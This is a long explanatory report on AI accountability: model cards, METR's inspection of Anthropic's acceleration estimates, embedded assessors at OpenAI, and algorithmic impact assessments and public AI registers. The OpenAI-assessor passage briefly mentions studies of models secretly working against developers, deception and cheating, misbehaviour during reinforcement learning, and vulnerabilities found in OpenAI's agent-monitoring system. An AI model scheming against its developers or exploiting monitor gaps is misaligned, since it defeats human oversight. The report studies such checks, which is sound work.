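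Neither index measures whether anyone uses the documents. The best evidence on this comes from a 2024 study by Weixin Liang and colleagues of 32,111 model cards on Hugging Face, where developers share models for others to download. Most of the heavily downloaded models had cards, but the cards varied greatly in how informative they were. Developers filled in the section on training most often and those on environmental impact, limitations and evaluation least often, so a user choosing between two models would often not learn where they fail.

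The researchers then wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models that had poor cards or none. Weekly downloads tended to rise moderately afterwards. If the new cards caused the rise, documentation can win a developer more users, which is the kind of reward the unravelling theory depends on. But the study doesn't show that documentation makes developers more careful, because the researchers wrote the cards and the models stayed the same. Nor does it show that users chose more safely, because clear instructions can attract downloads and a frank list of faults can prevent them. It is also unclear how far the result applies to a company like OpenAI, whose customers mostly know its products already and don't browse a catalogue of thousands of models.

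A company can also score well on its documents and still behave badly. The Future of Life Institute's graders found Meta's whistleblowing policy reasonable on paper, but marked the company down for enforcing an agreement that barred a former employee from criticising it. They saw similar gaps between policy and conduct at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Alibaba. They noticed these gaps only because they also had press reports and other outside evidence.

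The transparency index measures what companies disclose, not how they behave. For the indicator on risk testing, IBM reported its model's scores in seven categories of harm, which ranged from 0.81 for leaking personal information to 0.87 for deception, where higher is better. IBM earned the point for publishing the results, and would have earned it even if every score had been 0.2.

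## What outside inspectors found when they checked company reports

Someone independent has to see a company's records to find out whether its published account is true. METR has done this at Anthropic several times. In November 2026 it published an estimate of how much faster Anthropic was improving its models, and a review of what Anthropic had said publicly about this in August.

### What METR saw at Anthropic

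METR assigned the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff to the assessment from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and studied internal data on test scores, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but it used Anthropic's models for free, mostly to analyse the data. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, adds that Anthropic could decline individual requests, although it gave METR more access than METR had expected. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models itself, so it relied on Anthropic's records of how they had performed.

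Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. A well-specified task has a clear goal and a result that somebody can check. The main public evidence is an index that combines scores from many tests. If a company's index used to rise by 10 points a year and now rises by 19, progress is 1.9 times as fast. METR's answer depended heavily on how it did the calculation:

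| Method | Estimated speed compared with before |
|---|---|
| Main analysis of Anthropic's models | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Alternative choices in the analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Other developers' models included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised it |

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration.

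Inside access affected the result, because the scores of unreleased models made a lasting acceleration more plausible. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who saw only the released models could argue that Anthropic had made one large jump and then gone back to its old pace. Inspectors can also be more sceptical than a company's own staff. In informal Slack polls, Anthropic's employees said that its best internal model made them about 12 times faster. METR treated this as very loose evidence, since a researcher who sets up an experiment in an afternoon may still have to wait for the chips to run it.

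### What the August report left out

In the public version of its risk report, published on 14 August, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Anthropic's own safety policy sets a threshold at that factor. According to Cotra's summary, the company meets it if it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and if AI is plausibly the cause.

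METR read a private version of the report. According to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate of the acceleration in that version was just below two, and the company thought this was more likely to be too high than too low. But Anthropic also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one of the company's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

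The public sentence matched Anthropic's central estimate, so it wasn't false. But a reader could have taken it to mean 1.3 as easily as 1.97, and would not have guessed that the company thought it might already have passed 2. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its models as of 15 July was low. The review also said those models had plausibly already crossed the threshold, which was meant to give early warning.

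By early November, Anthropic was telling investors that it might be about to meet the threshold. METR published its findings on 5 November. The next day Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on the project, wrote that Anthropic seemed to have crossed the threshold already. On 10 November, Anthropic said in an amended registration statement that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". Because the policy covers expected as well as observed progress, Anthropic could say it had met the threshold without agreeing with Cotra about its current models.

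The dates don't show whether pressure from METR's inspection led Anthropic to correct itself. Anthropic used the word "imminently" before METR published, but after METR had finished 11 weeks of work at the company. Anthropic's models had also improved since August, which could explain the change.

### Redactions, and a check that Anthropic dropped

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from METR's assessment. METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether its own findings depended on that material. METR published a table of the kinds of evidence it could not describe, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

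Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other laboratories how to go faster. That is a reasonable worry, including for people who want AI development to slow down. But it means companies will be most secretive about speeding up their research, because the best evidence that they have done so is often a description of how they did it.

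Redactions mattered less in two reviews by METR. METR (2025) reviewed an Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by its models and found the redactions justified on balance and accurately marked. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR said it had seen no redacted information that was important to its conclusions, except where it noted otherwise.

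METR had planned to check how Anthropic divided its compute between capabilities and safety. According to Bot Mutiny, Anthropic dropped this check partway through the assessment, before METR had reached any conclusion. The public therefore still has only Anthropic's word that safety takes 6% of its research compute. Anthropic may have had an innocent reason, such as a shortage of staff time, but inspectors cannot promise the public an answer if the company can drop the question partway through.

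### Embedded assessors at OpenAI

On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations whose staff would assess its models and safeguards from inside the company. Their tasks differ considerably:

| Assessor | Subject | Arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months, with two public reports |
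| Goodfire | What happens inside a model during training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some publication |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by reward), and the monitoring of its AI systems | METR sets its own priorities within the agreed run and access |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating | Six weeks from early December, with a public report |

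Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the terms of its access in unusual detail. Transluce's staff will see a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, and can read the models' raw reasoning. They can also review selected tests and many transcripts of past runs. Transluce may ask for more, but OpenAI decides whether to provide it. Transluce will publish what it requested, what OpenAI refused, and how this affected its conclusions.

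If Transluce and OpenAI disagree about access or redactions, Transluce raises the dispute first with its contact at OpenAI, then with OpenAI's executives and the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. It can also go directly to the committee, which has some power over the company but is part of OpenAI's own governance.

Transluce accepts no payment, but OpenAI provides it with compute, equipment and desks. OpenAI must approve each member of Transluce's team, screening for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* also lists conflict disclosures and "cool off periods" among the rules for all four assessors.

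Transluce controls the text of its report, but OpenAI sees it in advance and can request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce also cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. This seems to be the most serious restriction, because companies also publish system cards too late to warn anyone about internal use. The board committee will receive the unredacted findings.

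Under Apollo Research's terms, quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), OpenAI cannot redact a finding simply because it is unfavourable. But Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently. If an engineer mentioned that a monitor had been switched off for a weekend, for example, Apollo would need to find the logs or ask OpenAI to confirm it. If OpenAI declined, Apollo could report the refusal and explain how the refusal limited its conclusions.

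Sam Altman pledged in September to give embedded evaluators the same access as employees. Transluce says its own access is not comparable. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many safety researchers think the programme falls far short of the promise. Mowshowitz agrees, but he is glad that OpenAI chose credible partners without being forced to. OpenAI presents the programme as fulfilling its commitments under the White House accord.

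Altman's pledge followed a similar one by Anthropic, which promised to let outside evaluators see as much as its own risk assessment teams do. On paper, this is much broader than six weeks with selected tests. However, OpenAI has signed agreements with named organisations and detailed terms, while Anthropic still chose what an outsider could examine during METR's autumn work. The two companies can't be compared fairly until evaluators at both can describe what they asked for and didn't get.

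Inspection can lead to repairs even without much publicity. METR and another nonprofit, Redwood Research, spent three weeks testing the system OpenAI uses to monitor its internal AI agents, and found vulnerabilities in the version that existed up to 21 July. OpenAI says it has patched those affecting systems in use. METR has not verified this, but OpenAI's statement is more direct evidence that a company changed its conduct than anything in the transparency scores.

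### Three dismissals

Inspectors depend on employees to explain what the records mean and what they leave out. On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". The Associated Press reported both sides' accounts in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It also said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

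The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its interests before safety. Korbak said he was told that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three said they feared the company's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

Outsiders can't tell from these accounts who is right. A company with dangerous technology needs rules about sensitive information, and a researcher can break them with good intentions. But employees can become more careful without knowing who was right. If they are unsure which conversations with an evaluator are safe, some will say less, and the evaluator may never learn what it missed. The attestation rule could add to the problem, because asking OpenAI to confirm a story about a monitor may require Apollo to repeat details that only a few people knew.

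### Who inspects the inspectors

The evaluators also have reasons to be cautious about criticising companies. One member of METR's team had discussed a job with Anthropic, received an offer and declined it. METR disclosed this, and a colleague without the conflict reviewed that person's work. METR also acknowledged that it might lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions. Refusing payment removes the most obvious conflict of interest, but evaluators still depend on companies for access and can evaluate little without it.

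Goodfire's independence is more open to question. According to Mowshowitz, The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. He thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work, which may help OpenAI's researchers but is less useful as a check on the company.

Assessments described as "independent" can also be quite limited. Before Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) assessed how far the model could carry out AI research. METR relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a completed questionnaire and an interview with one employee. It also ran a few tests of its own over ten working days. METR drafted the summary for the system card, Anthropic reviewed it and could edit it, and METR approved the final text. METR disclosed these limits, so a careful reader can give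 the result less weight.

Financial auditors face similar temptations. The company being audited pays them, and it can replace them. The main differences lie in the rules around the auditor:

| | Audit of a listed American company | AI evaluations at Anthropic and OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who appoints the inspector? | A committee of independent directors | The company invites the evaluator, and OpenAI approves each of Transluce's staff |
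| What standard applies? | Accounting rules for the company, and auditing standards that a public regulator enforces | Mostly the evaluator's own methods |
| What if evidence is missing? | The auditor must qualify its opinion or decline to give one | The evaluator may explain how the gap affects its conclusions |
| Who is liable? | Investors can sue the auditor, and regulators can penalise it | An evaluator mainly risks its reputation and its access |

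A standard for AI evaluation is beginning to emerge. Transluce will document the conditions it works under using AEF-1, published by the AI Evaluator Forum. But AEF-1 covers only the conditions of an inspection, not how much evidence justifies calling a risk "low". Accountants, by contrast, have detailed rules about when a sale counts as revenue.

The public can't see the redacted material, but it doesn't see a financial auditor's working papers either. Investors accept a short opinion because the auditor has followed known rules and may be penalized for a bad mistake. Until AI evaluators work under similar rules and penalties, readers have more reason than investors do to ask for the evidence itself. Audits can fail even with these safeguards, as they did at Enron, whose auditor also earned large consulting fees from the company.

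### How far one check carries

In its earlier review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from automated research was very low, but not that Anthropic had shown it. A staff survey that Anthropic cited had too few participants and crude answer options, and Anthropic had counted one missing response as negative. METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based on the published evidence alone, but other evidence, including its own tests, persuaded it. In response to the review, Anthropic drafted changes to the report, which METR expected to appear in the public version.

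In both February and August, the outside review supported Anthropic's overall conclusion more strongly than it supported the way Anthropic presented the evidence. A reader of an unchecked Anthropic report might reasonably give its broad conclusion some credit but be wary of a carefully worded statement about a figure close to a threshold. Two reviews by the same evaluator, on the same kind of risk, don't support much more than that, and they provide almost no evidence about a company that has never allowed an outside inspection.

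How the reports are chosen for checking also matters. Suppose a company publishes ten reports and two are misleading. An inspector who picks three at random has a 53% chance of finding at least one misleading report. If the company picks the three, the chance may be zero. Random selection would also give the company a reason to take care over all ten, because it couldn't know which ones the inspector would read. So far, companies have agreed to each review in advance. METR warned after its 2025 review that its practices would not withstand a developer trying to game them.

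Honest reports can also be wrong because the company doesn't know the facts. In August, Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in a classifier and revised its past assessment of chemical and biological risks, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's reading of the company's report. Anthropic deserves credit for volunteering this. But an inspector who had compared its earlier reports with what its staff believed at the time would have found that they matched, and would have had to test the classifier to find the gap.

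## How impact assessments work and what studies of them show

An inspector inside an AI company can check how the company tested a model, but not how customers will use it. One civil servant might use the model to draft emails, where a mistake is usually just a nuisance. A colleague might use the same model to choose which welfare claims to investigate for fraud, and a mistake there could leave a family without rent money.

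Impact assessments usually examine a particular application of a model, because the model's system card can't cover the effects of every use. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* gives two examples, both of which could involve the same model. A department must assess its use of AI to summarise a client's information for an officer who is deciding whether the client qualifies for a programme, but it doesn't have to assess its use of AI to summarise an unclassified news article for its staff.

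### From environmental statements to algorithms

Impact assessments come from environmental law. Since 1970, the US National Environmental Policy Act has required federal agencies to study the environmental effects of major projects before approving them. An agency that wants to build a dam publishes a draft environmental impact statement, and the public can comment on it. Governments and companies later adopted similar assessments for privacy, data protection and human rights.

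*Algorithmic Impact Assessments* (Reisman, Schultz and colleagues, 2018), from the New York research group AI Now, proposes impact assessments for algorithms used by public agencies. An agency would first tell the public which automated systems it used or wanted to acquire, and explain their purpose and reach. It would also assess each system for inaccuracy, bias and harm, and say how outside researchers could examine it. The public could then comment before the agency committed to a system. People affected could use a formal process to challenge an agency that published an inadequate assessment or failed to correct a harmful system.

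This proposal goes further than the data protection assessments that European law requires, which organisations don't have to publish and which include no built-in review by outside researchers.

Reisman and colleagues wanted the assessment process to cover every system, including those an agency gets for free. Palantir, a data analysis company, had given its software to the New Orleans police, which made the arrangement less visible to the city council than a purchase would have been. After journalists exposed the agreement, the mayor's office declined to renew it. Publicity may well have changed the city's conduct, but it came from a news report, not an assessment.

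### Canada's scoring scheme

Canada's federal government was the first to put such a scheme into practice. Its rules took effect in 2019, and new systems had to comply from April 2020. They cover about 97 federal institutions but not private companies, the Canada Revenue Agency or national security systems. They also exempt systems from before April 2020, unless a department significantly modifies them.

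A department completes an online questionnaire when it starts designing a system, and again before launch. According to the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, 65 questions about risk produce a "raw impact score" of up to 169. Another 41 questions, worth up to 77 points, ask what the department has done to reduce the risks. If it earns at least 80% of those points, it can deduct 15% from its raw score. The result, as a percentage of 169, determines the impact level:

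- Level I (little or no impact): up to 25%
- Level II (moderate): 26% to 50%
- Level III (high): 51% to 75%
- Level IV (very high): 76% or more

Suppose a federal department wants a tool that ranks job applicants, which the rules would cover. The topics below come from the Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2025), but the department's scores are invented:

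| Area | One of the topics | Maximum | Department's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project | Whether the service is under intense public scrutiny | 22 | 12 |
| System | Who developed it | 17 | 8 |
| Algorithm | Whether it is secret or hard to explain | 15 | 10 |
| Decision | Whether it concerns jobs, benefits, immigration or something else | 8 | 4 |
| Impact | How long the effects last and whether they are reversible | 52 | 32 |
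| Data | Whether the training data represent the people assessed | 55 | 26 |
| Total | | 169 | 92 |

The raw score of 92 is 54% of the maximum, so the tool starts at Level III. If the department earns 62 of the 77 mitigation points, it passes the 80% threshold, so the score falls to 78.2, or 46%, and the tool moves down to Level II. With 61 points, the department would get no deduction.

That single point matters because the level determines what the department must do next. Canada last amended its rules in June 2025. The main duties below appear both in the 2023 text of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* and in the draft revision, the Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024):

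| | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts who must review the system | None | At least one | At least one | At least two |
| Who can make the final decision | The system | The system | A human | A human |
| Approval needed from above the programme | None | None | Head of the department | Treasury Board, a committee of ministers |

The directive would let the tool reject applicants without a human making the final decision if it had 62 mitigation points, but with 61, a human would have to decide and the head of the department would have to approve the system.

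Mitigation points are also interchangeable, so the department could earn its 62nd point for protecting applicants' privacy, which would not make the ranking fairer. The World Privacy Forum's *AI Governance on the Ground* discusses the risks of reducing an assessment to a score.

Departments must also choose the lowest-scoring option when they don't know the answer to a question, which may reward ignorance. This is cautious for mitigation questions, because a department gets no credit for a safeguard it can't confirm, but for risk questions it makes the system look safer. A department that never checks its training data for bias could therefore get a lower risk score than one that checks and finds some.

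The department must publish its final results on a government website before the system goes into use. One published example, the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results*, covers a tool that prioritises work on employment insurance claims. Under an earlier version of the scoring, the tool got a raw score of 30 and a mitigation score of 29, which put it at Level I. The department therefore did not have to commission an expert review or notify claimants. It said that officers would recalculate a claim if the client asked about it. That helps people who notice a problem, but a claimant who doesn't know that software is ordering the queue has less reason to ask. The 2024 draft proposed requiring a notice at every level.

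### Article 27 of the EU's AI Act

Article 27 of the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires some users of "high-risk" AI to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment. The high-risk category includes many systems used in hiring, welfare and lending. The requirement applies to public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and companies that use AI to judge people's creditworthiness or to assess risk and set prices for life and health insurance. It exempts systems that help run critical infrastructure.

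A city council that ranks job applicants with AI would therefore have to assess the tool, as would a bank that scores borrowers with AI. An ordinary private employer would not, even if it used the same tool as the council. Ljungholm (2026) argues that the duty should cover every high-risk commercial use.

Before first using the system, the organisation must describe:

- how it will use the system in its work
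- how long and how often it will use it
- which groups of people the system is likely to affect
- what specific harms they may suffer
- how humans will oversee the system
- what it will do if the harms occur, including how it will govern the system and handle complaints

The organisation can use the developer's information about the system's risks, so good system documentation makes the assessment easier. It can also rely on an earlier assessment of a similar use, but must update anything that has changed. An Article 27 assessment produces no score and has no equivalent of Canada's four levels.

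The organisation sends its results, on a standard template, to the national market surveillance authority, the regulator that enforces the Act. Public bodies must also put a summary in an EU database. The public can read most of the database, but not the entries on policing, migration and border control. Banks and insurers don't have to publish even a summary, so a rejected borrower may never see what the bank wrote about the risks to people like her, although the regulator can.

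### Testing both schemes

Data & Society's *Assembling Accountability*, a report from another New York research group, compares impact assessments in several fields and identifies ten components that they share. It concludes that none of the existing schemes for algorithms handles all ten adequately. The table applies the ten to Canada's scheme and Article 27:

| Component | Canada | Article 27 |
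|---|---|---|
| Source of legitimacy | A government directive | EU legislation |
| Actor and forum | The department answers to the Treasury Board and its secretariat | The organisation using the system answers to a national regulator |
| Catalysing event | A new or significantly changed system for decisions about clients | First use of a covered system |
| Time frame | During design, before launch and at scheduled reviews | Before first use, with updates |
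| Public access | Final results online | A summary from public bodies only |
| Public consultation | Earns points but is optional | Not required |
| Method | A scored questionnaire | A written description |
| Assessors | The department, with expert review from Level II | The organisation using the system |
| Impacts | Rights, dignity, health, economic interests and the environment | Harms to people's fundamental rights |
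| Harms and redress | The department tells clients how to challenge a decision | The organisation describes how it handles complaints |

Canada gives the public better access to impact assessment results, but the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Realising the potential of algorithmic accountability mechanisms* (2022) found it unclear whether people could discuss them with the government or contest them. Under Bovens's definition, receiving information alone would not make the public an accountability forum.

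Canada's scheme gives little weight to consultation. Of the 77 mitigation points, only 10 are for consulting people, and some of those are for consulting other officials. A department needs 62 points for the full 15% deduction and can earn 67 from the other questions, so it can get the deduction without consulting anyone the system affects, such as job applicants or benefit claimants.

In both schemes, the organisation that wants to use the system also assesses it. Canada adds peer review from Level II upwards. According to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* (2025), reviewers should start by comparing the department's answers with the evidence and confirming the impact level. If they find a discrepancy, they should stop until the department has dealt with it.

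The department chooses the reviewers, though, and instead of their full report it can publish its own summary, written in consultation with them. Under the guide, departments should look out for conflicts of interest, including payment for the review. Level I systems get no review at all, which is a larger gap. A department that wrongly places its system at Level I avoids the check most likely to catch the mistake. The Treasury Board's staff can still ask for evidence, but somebody has to suspect a problem first.

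Redress is weak in both schemes. A Canadian applicant can challenge a decision about her through any existing appeal process, and a European can complain to the regulator that an organisation has broken the AI Act. Neither scheme has a procedure for challenging the assessment itself as inadequate, which Reisman and colleagues wanted. Europeans would also find it hard to contest an assessment because they would not have seen it.

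### What trials and audits have found

Canadian departments were slow to publish their assessments. An early Globe and Mail investigation, cited in Research Money's *New algorithmic assessment tool promotes responsible use of AI in government*, found that only one had been submitted, by the Treasury Board itself. By February 2022, nearly two years after compliance became compulsory, the Ada Lovelace Institute counted five published assessments.

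We can't calculate a compliance rate without knowing how many systems needed an assessment, though five seems very few for a government of that size. Canada's first AI register, published in November 2025, lists over 400 systems in more than 40 institutions (Guha, 2026). Many of those systems may not make or support decisions about individuals, and some may predate the rules. To calculate the rate, an auditor would have to determine which systems the rules covered and check whether each has a published assessment.

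The World Privacy Forum found in 2024 that nearly half the published assessments covered systems in the immigration department. That department may automate more decisions than others or follow the rules more carefully. The assessments improved when departments involved people from several disciplines. This suggests that officials can learn from the process, although a better assessment doesn't necessarily mean a fairer system.

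The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, designed an assessment for companies that wanted to use medical images held by the National Health Service to develop AI. Under its proposal, a company would write down the possible harms of its product. Patients and other members of the public would discuss these harms at a workshop, and the company would then revise its assessment. A committee would consider the assessment when deciding whether to give the company the data.

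This design has an advantage over Canada's lower levels because someone outside the project can refuse the applicant something it needs. In 2022 the NHS AI Lab committed to a trial. But the institute itself said that such assessments needed extensive testing before they became law, and a design and a commitment to test it don't show whether companies would build safer products.

Dutch public bodies have piloted a similar tool, the Fundamental Rights and Algorithms Impact Assessment. The Government of the Netherlands (2024) report on the pilots recommends sharing work when several municipalities use the same algorithm, and finding out whether the tool could meet the requirements of Article 27. Sharing would save time, but a municipality that copied its neighbour's assessment could miss differences in how its own staff used the algorithm's results.

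All this evidence is about whether organisations complete assessments and how to make the process easier. None of these projects compared similar systems with and without an assessment to see which treated people better.

### Evidence from environmental assessment

Environmental assessment is more than 50 years old, but researchers know much more about its procedures than about its effects. In 2020 the White House Council on Environmental Quality reported that American agencies took an average of four and a half years to complete an environmental impact statement, and that the final documents averaged more than 600 pages. These figures show that the law creates a great deal of work for agencies, but they don't measure its environmental benefits, such as the number of wetlands saved.

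Reisman and colleagues acknowledge that the American law has not solved environmental problems, but say observers credit it with making agencies more sensitive to environmental values and informing the public. That credit is based on informed judgement rather than measurement. A 2007 review by Stephen Jay and colleagues concluded that environmental assessments had a relatively weak influence on planning decisions.

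Timing may be one reason. The Scottish Government's *Impact assessment in governments*, a literature review, describes several studies in which officials carried out assessments after making the main decisions. Some health impact assessments were not finished in time for decision-makers to see them. Article 27 could have the same problem because it requires an assessment only before first use, by which time a city council may already have bought the system and trained its staff. Canada's rules are better on timing because they require the assessment to start at the design stage.

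The American law also doesn't require an agency to choose the least harmful option. In *Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council* (1989), the Supreme Court held that the law prohibits uninformed decisions but not unwise ones, so an agency can approve a project after accurately describing the serious damage it would cause.

Studies that look for changed decisions could still underestimate the effect of assessments. Suppose an engineer moves a planned road away from a marsh because she knows an assessment is coming. The published statement will describe only the new route, and a researcher who compares it with the final decision will find no change. An employer might also abandon a hiring tool as soon as it sees the questionnaire. Researchers could detect these early changes by comparing early plans from agencies that face the requirement with those from agencies that don't, but such plans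 are often private.

### Who decides what counts as harm

The most fundamental criticism of impact assessments is that they can measure the wrong thing. Metcalf, Moss and colleagues argue in *Algorithmic Impact Assessments and Accountability* that an "impact" is a measurable substitute that assessors choose for a harm. For example, an environmental assessment might estimate how much a factory will pollute a river, but people fear the illness or ruined crops that could result. If the assessor chooses the wrong substitute, the assessment can be accurate and still miss the harm.

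Data & Society gives the example of a hiring algorithm that makes more errors for one sex than the other. The impact is the difference in errors, and the harm is that people unfairly lose the chance of a job. Suppose the tool wrongly rejects 10% of qualified women and 10% of qualified men. An assessor who measures only the difference between the sexes will report no impact, even though the tool wrongly rejects 100 of every 1,000 qualified applicants.

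Systems can also do harm when they work perfectly. If police use facial recognition at a demonstration, people may stay away because they fear being identified. A more accurate system would lead to fewer wrongful arrests but might frighten more people, so an assessment that measured only error rates would record an improvement even if more people stayed away.

Canada's questionnaire avoids the narrowest version of this problem by covering rights, dignity and health as well as performance. But the department decides whether each effect is "moderate" or "high". In the hiring example, if officials had judged the impacts slightly less severe and the raw score had been 84 instead of 92, the tool would have been Level II without any credit for mitigation. They could have done this in good faith, since someone who has never been unemployed may underestimate the harm of a wrongful rejection.

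Metcalf and colleagues also warn that an organisation can act as its own forum. A company that commissions a human rights assessment usually decides for itself which findings to act on. Defenders of these assessments reply that the public can still criticise or boycott the company. This argument is weaker when applied to a welfare office, because claimants can't go elsewhere.

The usual remedy is to involve outsiders, including the people affected. A benefit claimant may know that a two-week delay leads to eviction, which an official who sees only a slower queue would miss. Metcalf and colleagues want experts from different fields and affected communities to help define the impacts, rather than just comment on the organisation's list. Independent reviewers can then check whether the measures capture the harms.

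Letting people take part in impact assessments seems right, but it costs money and doesn't guarantee them influence. The Ada Lovelace Institute thinks some participation is better than none, but acknowledges that nobody has settled who should take part, who should pay, or how the discussion should affect the design. *The Uses and Limits of Algorithmic Impact Assessments* (Young and Kneese, 2025) describes a community-based assessment of a pilot in San José, California, that used software to interpret images. A front-page news story about the pilot appeared during the assessment. Young and Kneese think the most important question is how an organisation responds to the evidence.

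Governments sometimes change a system only after someone takes them to court. Ljungholm discusses two European cases in which outsiders challenged a government's system. The Dutch government used SyRI, which combined personal data from many agencies, to look for welfare fraud. In February 2020 a court in The Hague ruled that the law behind SyRI violated the right to private life, and the government stopped using it. Later that year, campaigners took legal action against a tool that the British Home Office used to sort visa applications, arguing that it discriminated by nationality. The Home Office withdrew the tool before the case reached a hearing. In both cases the campaigners defined the harm instead of the agency, and they could turn to a court with the power to stop the system.

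## What public registers and supplier fact sheets reveal, and who uses them

Someone who wants to challenge a government's use of AI first has to know about it. An AI register, a public list of the AI systems a government uses, is meant to help with this. Governments have published thousands of entries, and some also ask suppliers to fill in forms about their products. Four studies from 2026 examine the results.

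### What registers ask and what officials answer

Das and Guha (2026), in *A Global Comparison of Schemas, Transparency, and Interoperability in Public-Sector AI Registers*, compared 8,368 records covering 72 countries. They sorted the registers' questions into 23 topics and checked how often officials had answered. Every register named the system and the organisation responsible for it, and most described the system and its stage of development. Very few asked about the things that somebody harmed by a system would need to know:

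| Topic | Registers that ask about it |
|---|---|
| How to appeal | United States |
| Risks | Netherlands, United States |
| Legal basis | France, Netherlands |
| Evaluation by outsiders | France, United States |

Forms that cover more topics aren't necessarily filled in more completely. The US form covers 21 of the 23 topics, but on average agencies provided an answer only 55% of the time, while Argentina's covers five and officials answered them all. The US figure may be low partly because some questions apply only to certain uses.

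Citizens also can't assume that a system missing from a register is not in use. Das and Guha compared the 1,507 records in the Dutch register with 168 Dutch records in Public Sector Tech Watch, a European collection, and could confirm only nine systems that appeared in both. They may have missed some matches because the two sources name and group systems differently.

For *Bureaucratic Silences*, Das, Tessono and colleagues (2026) read all 409 entries in Canada's first federal AI register. They recorded what each entry revealed about the technology, the organisation around it, and the judgement of the staff who use it. Most entries focus on the technology and its hoped-for benefits, such as smaller backlogs. About 21% of the systems use personal information, and the entries for another 24% don't specify data practices. Few entries explain how staff learn to use a system or how they should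 weigh its output against other evidence.

This is a serious omission, because 86% of the systems are for government employees, and a system's effect on the public depends largely on what those employees do with it. For example, the Canada Border Services Agency uses a tool called SSAName3 to flag high-risk travellers and goods. According to the register, it draws on 28 banks of personal information, more than any other system listed. But the entry contains almost nothing about how officers review the matches, so a traveller can't tell whether a flag is a hint or triggers a compulsory search.

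The register has no entry named Chinook, a tool the immigration department has used to process visa and permit applications. Critics had already questioned the tool. The department may have listed it under another name, but an applicant who searched for "Chinook" would find nothing. Canada also has scored impact assessments, but Das and colleagues cite a count of 303 automated tools in which only 4% had a public government assessment. Some of the tools may have been exempt.

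The Canadian team read the register but did not observe any offices, so it may have missed good staff training that departments left out of their entries. It also interpreted the entries itself and did not measure how consistently its members coded them. Dipto Das and Shion Guha worked on all three register studies described here, so agreement among the studies is weaker evidence than if separate teams had done them.

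### How a new edition can erase an old answer

Das, Vashistha and colleagues (2026), in *Palimpsestic Accountability in the US Federal AI Inventories*, tracked the US inventories through three editions. (A palimpsest is a manuscript written over an erased text.) The inventories don't give systems permanent ID numbers, so the researchers matched entries by name and description with software, then checked doubtful pairs by hand. They linked 1,332 uses of AI between the 2024 and 2025 inventories, but probably missed some that agencies had renamed or merged.

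The form changed substantially each time:

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entries | 710 | 2,133 | 3,611 |
| Fields | 10 | 62 | 36 |
| Type of AI | In the agency's own words | Not asked | Chosen from a list |
| Can it act without direct human involvement? | Not asked | Asked | Not asked |
| Have its operators had training? | Not asked | Not asked | Asked for some uses |
| Can people appeal? | Not asked | Asked for some uses | Asked for some uses |

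These changes can look like changes in the government's behaviour. In 2024, an agency that summarised long reports with commercial AI had to list that use individually. In 2025, it could tick a box for the whole agency. The share of agencies reporting such summaries rose from 39% to 87%, which probably reflects both real growth and the easier form. In 2025, 37 of 45 agencies named Microsoft Copilot, but the form had no questions about the data or oversight involved in each use.

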